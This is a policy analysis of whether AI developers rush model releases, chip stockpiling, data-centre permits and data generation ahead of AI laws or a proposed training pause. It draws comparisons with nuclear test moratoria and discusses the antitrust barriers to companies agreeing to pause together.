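| 1 January 2026: California's SB 53 | GPT-5.1 (12 November), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (17 February), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February) |
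| 2 August 2026: EU enforcement begins | Claude Fable 5 (9 June), Claude Opus 5 (24 July), GPT-5.6 (by early August) | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September), GPT-6 Astra (3 September), Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
| 1 January 2027: New York and Illinois laws | OpenAI's successor to GPT-6.1 Astra (mid-November) | Too early to know |

Across the first three dates, this adds up to ten releases before and nine after. Choosing different models would change the counts, but there is no obvious rise in releases before the deadlines.

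The best candidate for a rush is autumn 2025. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagships within the next 24 days, and none of the three released another until February. Someone who knew only the dates might well conclude that the companies had hurried to release before SB 53 took effect.

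Competition explains the cluster better than SB 53 does. According to press reports in early December, Altman had declared a "code red" at OpenAI because of the threat from Google, and GPT-5.2 came out about ten days later. SB 53 mostly asked for reports that these companies already published in some form, so they could avoid little by releasing before it took effect. Developers also launched models in earlier Decembers, when no such law was about to start. Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023, and OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024. Many laws take effect on 1 January, so the usual end-of-year launches can look like a response to one of them.

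By contrast, releasing a model before 2 August 2026 brought almost no advantage. The duties had already applied to new models for a year, and only the powers to enforce them were new, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). From 2 August, a model released in July faced the same duties and possible fines as one released later. The main exception was the duty to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video, which systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet. Yet Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 nine days before 2 August, which is as close to the date as many releases that people might blame on a law.

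Developers apparently didn't rush to release models ahead of the four laws, but this is only weak evidence against the rush argument. None of the laws would halt releases, as a pause would, and developers would presumably hurry more to avoid a pause. If they had rushed ahead of these laws, that would have been strong evidence for the argument.

### How often a release lands near a date by chance

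Frontier developers release models so often that a launch near any given date means little. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. As The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported, the top position on that index changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. Over the period to June 2026, that is about once every seven weeks. If the changes came at random, the chance of at least one in any eight-week period would be

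1 − e^(−8/7) ≈ 0.68

or about two in three. Someone who checked the eight weeks before each of the four legal dates would expect to find a new leader before two or three of them even if developers had never heard of the laws. For the 16 weeks around a single date, the chance is about 90 per cent.

The true chance may be even higher, because the lead seems to have changed more regularly than it would at random. Random gaps averaging seven weeks would have a median of about five weeks, but the median time in the lead was about seven. If the lead changed exactly every seven weeks, every eight-week period would contain a change.

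The figure is lower if we count only the times when one lab overtook another. Globaïa, which makes visualisations of global trends, uses Epoch's data to count 12 such changes since March 2023, or about one every 16 weeks. At that rate, the chance of a change in any eight-week period is about 40 per cent, which is still high enough that a single new leader before a deadline would be weak evidence of a rush.

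Ordinary releases are more frequent than changes of lead. The European delays report covers 375 releases from just four companies, or about one every eight days. At that rate, there is a nearly 50% chance that at least one of them would release something in the five days after a randomly chosen date.

These four legal dates are also too few to reliably reveal even a large rush. At one change of lead every seven weeks, the eight-week periods before the dates would together contain about 4.6 changes by chance. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5 per cent, a researcher would need to see at least nine. If the laws doubled the rate before each date, to an average of 9.1 changes in total, a researcher using that threshold would detect the rush only about 56 per cent of the time.

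### The elections, the pause bill and the January laws

No news report, company statement or leak from October to early December 2026 appears to show that a developer moved a release because of the November elections, the pause bill or the laws that start in January. This isn't strong evidence that nobody did, because a company that cut its testing to release a model before a law took effect would have good reasons not to admit it, and a rush that began after the elections might still be under way.

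OpenAI's mid-November release replaced the model that the company had shelved in September, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to launch it as soon as it was ready. The release came within two weeks of the elections, but that timing alone doesn't show a rush.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says AI developers release models every two to six weeks. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 this autumn, and there are rumours of a GPT-6.2 from OpenAI. FutureSearch suggests that a good enough model could hold the lead for four weeks if it came out during a holiday lull in rivals' releases. A developer could therefore have a purely commercial reason to launch in December, but the release would look just like an attempt to get a model out before the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

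### Data that could settle the question

A proper test for a rush would require knowing when developers had planned to release their models. Without those dates, nobody can tell a hurried release from one that was always planned for that week. Suppose a company's models usually come out 20 days later than planned, but those planned for the month after a law takes effect come out 10 days early. That would be strong evidence of a rush, especially if models too small for the law to cover were still late as usual.

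Checking for a rush would also require data on how long each model was tested and any tests the company dropped. Two models might come out on the same day, one after three months of tests and the other after three weeks. The dates when training and internal use began could reveal a rush to train that the public would otherwise never see.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Commission may therefore know roughly when companies trained most of the large models on sale in Europe. It has to protect trade secrets, but it could publish the average time between notification and release for models that came out near the date a law took effect and for other models.

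The independent evaluators who work inside OpenAI and Anthropic could also record planned release dates and testing schedules, if the companies let them. They would have to do this before a law looked likely to pass, because a company that expects a deadline may change its plans and later present the new dates as the original ones.

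## Stockpiling chips, data and building permits before a limit

A developer can prepare for a limit on AI without releasing anything early. It can order chips, get permission to build data centres, start a large training run, or have its current models write training material for later ones. Release dates don't reflect any of this until long afterwards. For example, the United States stopped the sale of Nvidia H800 chips to China in October 2023. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model, which it had trained on 2,048 of those chips. If DeepSeek hurried to buy them, the models released around October 2023 would not have shown it.

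What a company rushes to get depends on the restrictions it expects. A limit on chip sales would make chips bought beforehand more valuable, but a limit on training would take away one of their main uses. The closest evidence on stockpiling comes from Chinese companies that expected limits on chip sales.

### Chinese purchases before US export controls

The United States first restricted sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800, which stayed within the rules because they exchange data with other chips more slowly. By the summer of 2023, Chinese companies feared that Washington would block sales of those too. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for 100,000 A800s to be delivered that year, and the rest was for chips to be delivered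 in 2024. At typical efficiency, 25,000 of those A800s could do 10^25 operations, the threshold in the pause bill, in a little over five weeks.

Many of the 2024 chips never arrived. The government published its new rule on 17 October 2023 and gave companies 30 days before it took effect. Nvidia tried to bring some deliveries forward into those 30 days, but six days after publication the government told it that the restrictions applied at once, so orders already placed were no use unless the chips had been delivered. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia might have to cancel about $5 billion of Chinese orders.

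The chips that did arrive lasted a while. Tencent said in November 2023 that it had enough for at least a couple more generations of its Hunyuan model, and Baidu said its reserve would last one or two years. Both companies were reassuring investors, but their claims are more believable because DeepSeek trained its V3 model in only about 57 days on a fairly small number of chips.

Chinese companies had more warning before the next restriction, which covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that supply data quickly to AI processors. The United States issued a rule restricting sales of this memory to China on 2 December 2024, and it applied from the end of that month. Reuters had reported in August that Huawei, Baidu and others had been stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory since early in the year, and that China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's revenue from these chips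 in the first half of 2024.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had accumulated 13 million memory stacks, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C processors. It later forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026. At that rate, CXMT would need more than six years to match the stockpile. Huawei also needed processor dies to use the memory. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of them from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through intermediaries. Each 910C uses two dies, so Huawei would have run out of them well before it ran out of memory, unless Chinese factories made more.

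A third rush, for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, mostly failed. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to The Information. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell them. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to 27 April and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion. Some of the orders were probably unrelated to the expected restriction, since many Chinese companies wanted chips that winter to run DeepSeek's new models.

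The gap between orders and deliveries was even wider in 2026, which made orders and licences a poor measure of stockpiles. The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, and Reuters soon reported orders for more than 2 million. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

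Chinese developers have also rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November, and lawmakers want to use the annual defence bill to permanently ban remote access to the most advanced chips. A company can't store rented computing time, but it can use more of it before a ban, for example to finish a training run.

The stockpiles seem to have given Chinese developers enough chips for a year or two of training at a time, but they did not end the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. Smuggled chips, rented chips and weaker chips that were still legal also reduced the controls' effect, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

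American developers would probably buy fewer chips before a training pause than these purchases suggest. A Chinese company that received its H800s in time could train on them for as long as they worked, but an American company couldn't use its chips to train a new frontier model once a pause began. The Chinese purchases are a better guide to how developers would respond to a law that limits the supply of computing power, which several American governments have been trying to pass.

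### Data-centre bills and ballots

On 24 June, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced H.R. 9442, a House bill identical to S. 4214, Sanders's bill for a national moratorium on data centres, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026). The bills would bar upgrades as well as new construction. They would apply to sites above 20 megawatts that use dense server racks or liquid cooling, and to any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, according to Live Trading News' *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026), an opinion piece that strongly opposes them. The freeze would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products before release and gave communities a veto over each site.

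The ban on upgrades would make stockpiling harder. A company that rushed to put up an empty building might not be allowed to fill it with chips later, and a company that stockpiled new chips might have nowhere to install them.

Voters have moved faster than Congress to limit data centres. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, Ballotpedia). They approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition, including five complete bans, and rejected 13 proposals that favoured data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

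Ballotpedia's count of 41 measures is the best figure for election day, and Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, independently gives the same number. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, give 47, which matches Ballotpedia's count plus the six measures that voters had decided earlier in the year. They also write that 44 of the 47 "passed", although opponents of data centres won many of these votes by defeating a measure. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives 45, a figure from an election-night tracker with its own definition of a data-centre measure. The six earlier votes and three due in December will bring the total for 2026 to 50.

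Local limits had delayed very little construction before the election. SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 local moratoriums against individual projects and found that they, together with New York's statewide pause, were likely to delay only three projects, with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to open across the country in 2027. Most of the moratoriums stopped new applications but left existing approvals in place. Others didn't cover the land where a project was planned. Brownsville, Texas, for example, had removed the land for SpaceX's planned data centre from the city limits.

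### Nine weeks between two freezes in Texas

Texas is a better place to observe how companies respond to a date they know in advance. In August, Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for new large data centres to connect to the electricity grid while ERCOT, the grid operator, audited them. On 21 September he also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres.

The second freeze did not immediately stop permitting. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reported that two campaign groups had found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. The regulator then suspended 17 construction permits and shut down an automated portal that had kept approving them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*.

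Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a freeze until the legislature passed new protections. She had predicted that Abbott would lift his freeze after the vote. Mesa (2026) reported in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that the regulator had resumed issuing permits by 16 November. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January, so developers had about nine weeks to get their permits before then.

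AI developers appear to be rushing to get building permits for data centres. Thomas (2026) wrote in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to get permits and build before new rules arrived. His company, Cleanview, checks the state's permit database every day. It found no approvals of gas plants to power data centres for almost two months, then approvals for 2.9 gigawatts of capacity within a few days, including 35 mobile generators for SpaceX. The *Financial Times* also reported a rush, according to Tom's Hardware.

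However, the burst of approvals is weaker evidence of a rush than it looks. A regulator that approves nothing for two months will issue many permits at once when it resumes, even if no developer has hurried. The companies must also have applied for those first permits before the freeze ended. Evidence of a rush would be an unusual number of new applications after 3 November, especially for sites where the developer wasn't yet ready to build.

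Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) identifies stormwater permits as one kind of application to look for. Developers need these permits before they clear land, and some now have reason to apply well before they need one. Rystad estimates that a new Texas freeze lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts of capacity, and that early applications could cut this to as little as 1.5 gigawatts. This is a forecast and doesn't show how many developers have applied early.

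The queue for grid connections is even less informative. It stood at 474 gigawatts in November, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. Thomas Gleeson, the state's chief utility regulator, has said much of this demand won't materialise, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). Developers can request power in several places and build in only one, so a longer queue may just mean more speculative requests. The freeze on grid approvals also outlasted the one on permits. ERCOT's report is due on 10 December, and until the state acts on it, a quick permit mainly helps developers that plan to generate their own power.

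Rushing for permits could also backfire. TD Cowen, an investment bank, thinks Abbott's "lame duck permitting push" will increase pressure on Hinojosa to take a firm stand, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*. Developers that already have permits may not mind, but those still waiting could face a longer freeze because others rushed.

There is no clear sign of a rush at the national level. Goldman Sachs strategist Rich Privorotsky has suggested that some companies could bring spending forward into 2027 to start projects before new rules apply. But the bank's October forecasts, made before the elections, don't show capacity moving earlier. Goldman raised its estimate of US capacity at the end of 2026 by 5 gigawatts, to 64, and cut its estimate for the end of 2027 by 5, to 90, according to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite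 opposition* (2026). If companies were only opening data centres sooner, the 2026 estimate would rise and the 2027 estimate would stay the same.

### Vested rights

A developer that has made enough progress on a project under the old rules can often finish it under them, even if the local government has since banned new projects. Lawyers call this a vested right, and states differ on how much progress it requires. California generally requires a building permit and substantial work in reliance on it. Washington State applies the rules in force when the developer filed a complete application. Texas law does much the same for permits from cities and counties, but not for those from state agencies such as its environmental regulator.

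Where rights depend on construction, developers have to start building early, which is expensive and hard to reverse. If an application is enough to secure those rights, they can file early for much less money and abandon the project later. A surge of applications in Washington would therefore be weaker evidence of future construction than a surge of building work in California.

New York set a stricter test for exemptions from its pause. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed an immediate one-year halt on issuing certain state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. She exempted only applications that officials had already judged complete, according to Mondaq's *New York's Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Developers had some warning, because the legislature had passed a tougher bill 40 days earlier, but rushing in an incomplete application would not have exempted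 them.

Limits on new construction make existing approvals more valuable. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports early market commentary that operating data centres and fully approved sites are gaining value because new competitors will find it harder to build. This gives developers another reason to collect permits before a ban, including for sites they intend to sell.

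Some developers may sue rather than hurry. Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year moratorium in May. A company with the right to buy 800 acres there sued, arguing that the county had no power to impose it and had made its purchase rights worthless. The county repealed the moratorium and replaced it with a new approval process, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026). Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) notes that courts have decided few such cases, so a developer can't count on winning.

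A vested right to finish a building would not give its owner a right to train a frontier model there. State land-use rules also would not prevent Congress from halting construction nationwide, although owners might claim compensation under the Constitution.

### Data and unfinished training runs

Developers increasingly train models on material that other models have written, such as practice problems, worked solutions and records of attempts at a task. A company that expects a limit on training could produce a large supply of this material beforehand. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that companies "might frontload data generation for later usage", and calls this one of the biggest pitfalls of a pause in which they would have to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers.

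Developers could generate a lot of text before a limit took effect. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of a word, needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one. If 10,000 H100s generate text at a fifth of the efficiency they achieve in training, they could produce about 10 trillion tokens in 29 days. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion. The text would take up roughly 40 terabytes, which fits on two large hard drives, so an outsider would be unlikely to notice the stockpile.

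Much of this text would be repetitive or wrong, and the developer would have to filter it. Models also learn some skills best from their own graded attempts, which can't be collected before the model exists. A developer could store the tasks and the programs that grade them, but would still need to do that part of the training after the limit ended.

A developer might not need to rush to generate data before the pause. The pause bill, as reported, would not stop it from generating text with a model already on the market, so it could apparently build up data throughout the pause. Under AI Futures Project's version, the developer would have to generate the data beforehand or find a way around the rule, such as having an outside company buy access to the model, generate the data as a customer and sell it back. The group would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data or training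 on their customers' data.

Developers can also store progress in an unfinished training run. They regularly save copies of a model during training, so if a law stopped a run 60 per cent of the way through, the company could finish it when the pause ended. This makes it less risky to start a run before a possible pause. But a saved copy loses value as researchers find better methods, and after a long pause the company might prefer to start again.

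### Compute overhang

Critics of a pause often argue that it would only store up progress for later. While training larger models was banned, factories would keep making chips and companies would keep installing them. When the pause ended, developers could use all of these chips at once, and model size could jump. This accumulated computing power is called a compute overhang.

Suppose the stock of AI chips triples every year and a pause lasts two years. Without the pause, developers might train a model with three times as much computing power after one year and nine times as much after two. If they had to pause, their first large training run afterward would use nine times as much. Society would then have months instead of years to adjust to the same increase, and safety researchers would not get to study the models in between.

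The main reply to the overhang argument is that companies would build less if they couldn't train. If the stock of chips grew by only 50 per cent a year during the pause, it would be 2.25 times as large after two years, rather than nine times. Even a ninefold jump would only bring developers to the scale they would have reached without the pause. So the argument gives a reason to fear a sudden restart, but it doesn't show that a pause would make AI more advanced by a given date than no pause would.

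How much building would slow depends on how much the chips can earn from uses other than training. Companies could use them to serve customers during a pause and move many of them to training within days of its end, so an overhang could form without any chips sitting idle. If customers' demand kept growing, sales to them could pay for new data centres all through the pause, and the reply would be much weaker. Building would also take time to slow. Rystad Energy estimates that about half of the US capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction, and companies would probably finish most of it.

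AI Futures Project also worries about unused computing power, mainly under international agreements. It calls the surplus "dry tinder" that could fuel very rapid progress if an agreement collapsed. An agreement could last for years or decades, and if countries had not prepared ways to check compliance, each might have to switch off most of its chips for a time. The group thinks this danger is smaller for a pause in the United States alone, which probably couldn't last much longer than a year because the group estimates that China would catch up in about that time.

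Fear of an overhang can also prolong a pause. A government that expects a sudden jump when it lifts the limit may keep postponing that date, and the potential jump grows while it waits. Letting developers increase the size of their training runs in steps would avoid a single jump, but the companies with the most stored chips and data would get a head start at each step.

### What would keep its value under a training limit

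| Stock | If the law limits chips or construction | If the law limits training |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Worth more, because rivals can't easily get them | Still useful for serving customers |
| Networks that join tens of thousands of chips for one run | Worth more | Mostly wasted until the limit ends |
| Building permits and half-built data centres | Worth more, if the law respects them | Valuable only if customers will fill the buildings |
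| An unfinished training run | No direct effect | Frozen, but the company may be able to resume it |
| Training data | No direct effect | Usable at once for models below the threshold, and later for larger ones |

A training limit would not make chips, data or building permits permanently useless, but chips are a poor thing to stockpile for a restart. Nvidia releases better ones every year or two, so a company that bought chips only to train on them after a long pause would restart with old equipment. It would do better to wait and buy new ones, unless it expected a shortage. It could still sensibly buy chips before the pause to serve customers, and outsiders could not tell those purchases from stockpiling.

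Data is much cheaper to keep than chips because it costs almost nothing to store and loses value mainly when someone builds a model that can generate better data. An effective pause would prevent anyone from building that model. A developer that thought a pause unlikely might therefore still use a few weeks of computing to generate data, even if it wouldn't buy a building full of chips on the same odds.

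## Rivals who agree to stop on a future date

Rivals who agree to stop on a future date can choose that date together, whereas companies can't choose when a law takes effect. Each rival can also watch what the other does in the final weeks and withdraw if it objects. The nuclear powers have made such agreements several times since 1958, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain first agreed to suspend nuclear tests.

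### Seventy days' notice in 1958

On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union stopped too. The suspension would begin on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. The United States then carried out 40 tests in the 70 days before the deadline. Three were high-altitude explosions over the South Atlantic that Eisenhower had approved in the spring. The other 37 took place in Nevada, eight in September and 29 in October, including four on the last day. The organisers cancelled another test because bad weather had delayed it past midnight.

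In the Nevada series, the weapons laboratories really did rush out many new designs. They carried out 37 tests there in seven weeks in 1958, compared with 29 in about 19 weeks the year before. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because about half of the 1958 tests were small safety experiments to check that an accident wouldn't set off a full nuclear explosion.

The United States also carried out 35 tests in the Pacific that year, but these can't have been a response to Eisenhower's date. They took months to prepare, and the last was on 18 August, four days before his offer. Governments had been discussing a test ban for more than a year, though, so the laboratories may have added some tests to the programme because of those discussions.

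The Soviet Union had already tried to choose a convenient date to stop testing. It carried out about a dozen tests in the four weeks to 22 March, then announced a halt on 31 March, just before the Americans were due to start testing in the Pacific. When the United States and Britain kept testing, the Soviet Union resumed on 30 September and carried out about 20 tests by 25 October. It carried out two more on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had begun. Britain carried out four tests between 22 August and 23 September.

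| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 (36 on some lists) | 5 |
| 1959 and 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 |

The moratorium reduced testing while it lasted. Even with the rush, the three countries carried out 116 tests between 1958 and 1960, fewer than the 165 they would have carried out at the 1957 rate.

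The moratorium ended abruptly when the Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing. It exploded a device on 1 September and had carried out 59 tests by early November, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. It must have spent months preparing during the moratorium. The United States carried out an underground test on 15 September but didn't start a new Pacific series until April 1962.

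From 1958 to 1962, the three countries carried out 362 tests, more than the 275 they would have reached at the 1957 rate. That rate is probably too low a benchmark, since the number of tests had risen from 33 in 1956 to 55 in 1957 and might have kept rising. So it is unclear whether the moratorium reduced testing over the five years or only changed when it happened.

### Later test treaties

The same three countries signed a treaty on 5 August 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. None of them rushed to test in the atmosphere that summer. The last American atmospheric test had been in November 1962 and the last Soviet one on 25 December. Both countries were catching up after the moratorium when the number of tests reached a record in 1962, and nobody had yet agreed on a treaty or a date, so the record was not a rush to beat the treaty. Negotiators settled the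 text in less than two weeks in July 1963, which left too little time to organise a new series of tests.

The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. Testing moved underground, and the United States carried out roughly twice as many tests after 1963 as it had up to then. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it didn't stop either country from developing new weapons.

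In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that gave much longer notice. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976, 21 months later. The United States carried out about half a dozen tests well above that limit in early 1976, the last on 17 March. Some of these would probably have happened anyway, since the country had tested weapons of that size for years. Both countries then said they would respect the limit, although neither ratified the treaty until 1990.

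France and China tested nuclear weapons shortly before the 1996 treaty that banned all nuclear explosions. In June 1995, President Chirac ended a three-year French halt and announced up to eight final tests, partly to collect data for computer simulations that would replace testing. After worldwide protests, France stopped at six, about as many as it used to carry out in a year. China carried out nine tests from 1992 to 1996, compared with four in the previous five years. Its last was on 29 July 1996, the day before it began a moratorium. Both countries signed the treaty that September and have announced no tests since, although the treaty has never entered into force.

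France probably would not have carried out its six tests if it had expected to be able to test later, but it gave up testing for good soon afterwards. An AI developer could similarly rush to run a few large experiments before a lasting halt. If the halt were short, as in 1958, the results of the rush might matter more than the halt.

### Proposals for AI companies to stop together

AI companies have not announced a date on which they will all stop. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* appealed to the US government. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), from five state legislators, called on the companies themselves to "immediately" set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which the companies would negotiate and independent organisations would verify. The signatories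 included Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who sponsored the California, New York and Illinois laws.

The legislators want the companies to work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable models. They don't explain how to measure this or what a company would have to stop doing. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents the framework as a step companies could take immediately while governments catch up.

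In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed a more detailed plan in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and notify the other developers, who would stop work on similar models. The developers would then study the danger and add safeguards, and would resume only when they reached agreed safety thresholds.

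This plan has no fixed start date for developers to beat, because the pause starts when a model fails a test. Releasing a model early wouldn't help much either, since developers would also have to restrict access to similar models already in use. They can't restrict a model that anyone can download, so the plan calls for them not to make frontier models downloadable.

A developer could still avoid a pause by choosing easy tests or delaying a test it expects its model to fail. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers or letting an outside auditor run the tests, but they don't specify how dangerous a model must be to fail or which other models count as similar. A competitor with a nearly finished model would have good reason to argue that the model wasn't similar.

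The plan comes in four versions. Pausing could be purely voluntary, developers could sign an agreement with each other, they could each sign a contract with the same auditor, or a law could require them to test and pause. The version chosen greatly affects whether the plan is legal.

### Why antitrust law could delay an agreement

American antitrust law forbids competitors from conspiring to restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause on releasing AI models looks very much like such an agreement.

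The companies could argue that they were protecting the public, but that defence has failed before. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected it from an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, price competition would lead to unsafe work. A judge might be more sympathetic if the danger were a catastrophe for people who had never bought the product, but a company's lawyers couldn't rely on that. If the defence failed, the company could face years of lawsuits and have to pay three times the damages.

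A company that pauses by itself runs little antitrust risk because it hasn't made an agreement with anyone. Companies that sign separate contracts with a shared auditor run more risk, since one company's failed test would still stop another's product. A formal agreement between companies is the riskiest. Felstead notes that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

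So companies that wanted to pause might first have to wait for legal protection. The Justice Department can tell companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, but its review can take months and doesn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. In June, the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were reviewing their guidance on agreements between competitors. A law that required the pause would remove most of the legal risk, though Congress might take longer to act than the agencies.

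Suppose five companies announce in January that they will pause once they have legal protection from antitrust law, which arrives in October. Each has nine months in which it expects a pause but can still train and release whatever it likes. A joint promise not to hurry in the meantime would carry the same legal risk as the pause, because it would also be an agreement to limit output. The companies might not even feel safe comparing release schedules to check whether anyone was rushing. Antitrust law could therefore lengthen the lead time and make it harder for the companies to prevent a rush during it.

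The state legislators' statement doesn't solve this problem because it gives the companies no immunity. Legislators who want an immediate agreement could help more by passing a narrow exemption, but a state exemption might not protect companies from federal claims. An agreement that included Chinese developers would also need the support of both governments.

### What the United States and China have agreed

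The U.S. and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on AI at a summit in September, along with a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the two sides would continue work on it when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The dialogue's aims included sharing good practice for testing advanced models and preventing misunderstandings (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

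The presidents met on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details or dates, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November.

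As far as the public knows, the two governments have not agreed to anything that would limit training or releases, so developers in neither country have a deadline to rush to release before. Even the incident channel needs a lot of preparation. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents and then agree which ones to pass on. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

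### Chip controls and the price of a deal

The US chip rule of 16 November came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Such controls could make it harder to agree on a slowdown. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article from LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, considers a deal that would limit the use of AI to improve AI. If China refuses, it can still try to use AI to find more efficient methods that make up for its shortage of chips. If it accepts and the controls stay in place, it gives up its best chance of catching up while American companies keep their larger supply of chips. LawAI calls that strictly worse for China than no deal, and proposes that the United States offer equal access to chips in return for a joint slowdown.

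"Strictly worse" goes too far, because a deal would also slow the United States and make a disaster less likely for both countries. Suppose Chinese leaders think they have a 20 per cent chance of catching up without a deal and a 5 per cent chance with one. They might still accept the deal if they thought the race was dangerous enough. The argument is strongest if they are more afraid of permanent American dominance than of losing control of AI.

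LawAI doesn't oppose chip controls before a deal, since the United States could offer to lift them as part of it. The offer would only work if China believed it. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American companies needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese officials could reasonably conclude from this that the controls are permanent.

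Bessent also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it is allowed to buy, because it is trying to build up its own industry. If so, the United States would have to offer something better to get much in return. China could also restart its research at any time after receiving the chips, and the United States couldn't take them back. Arms negotiators didn't have this problem when both sides were dismantling missiles. Delivering the chips in batches, each after a period of verified restraint, would reduce the risk.

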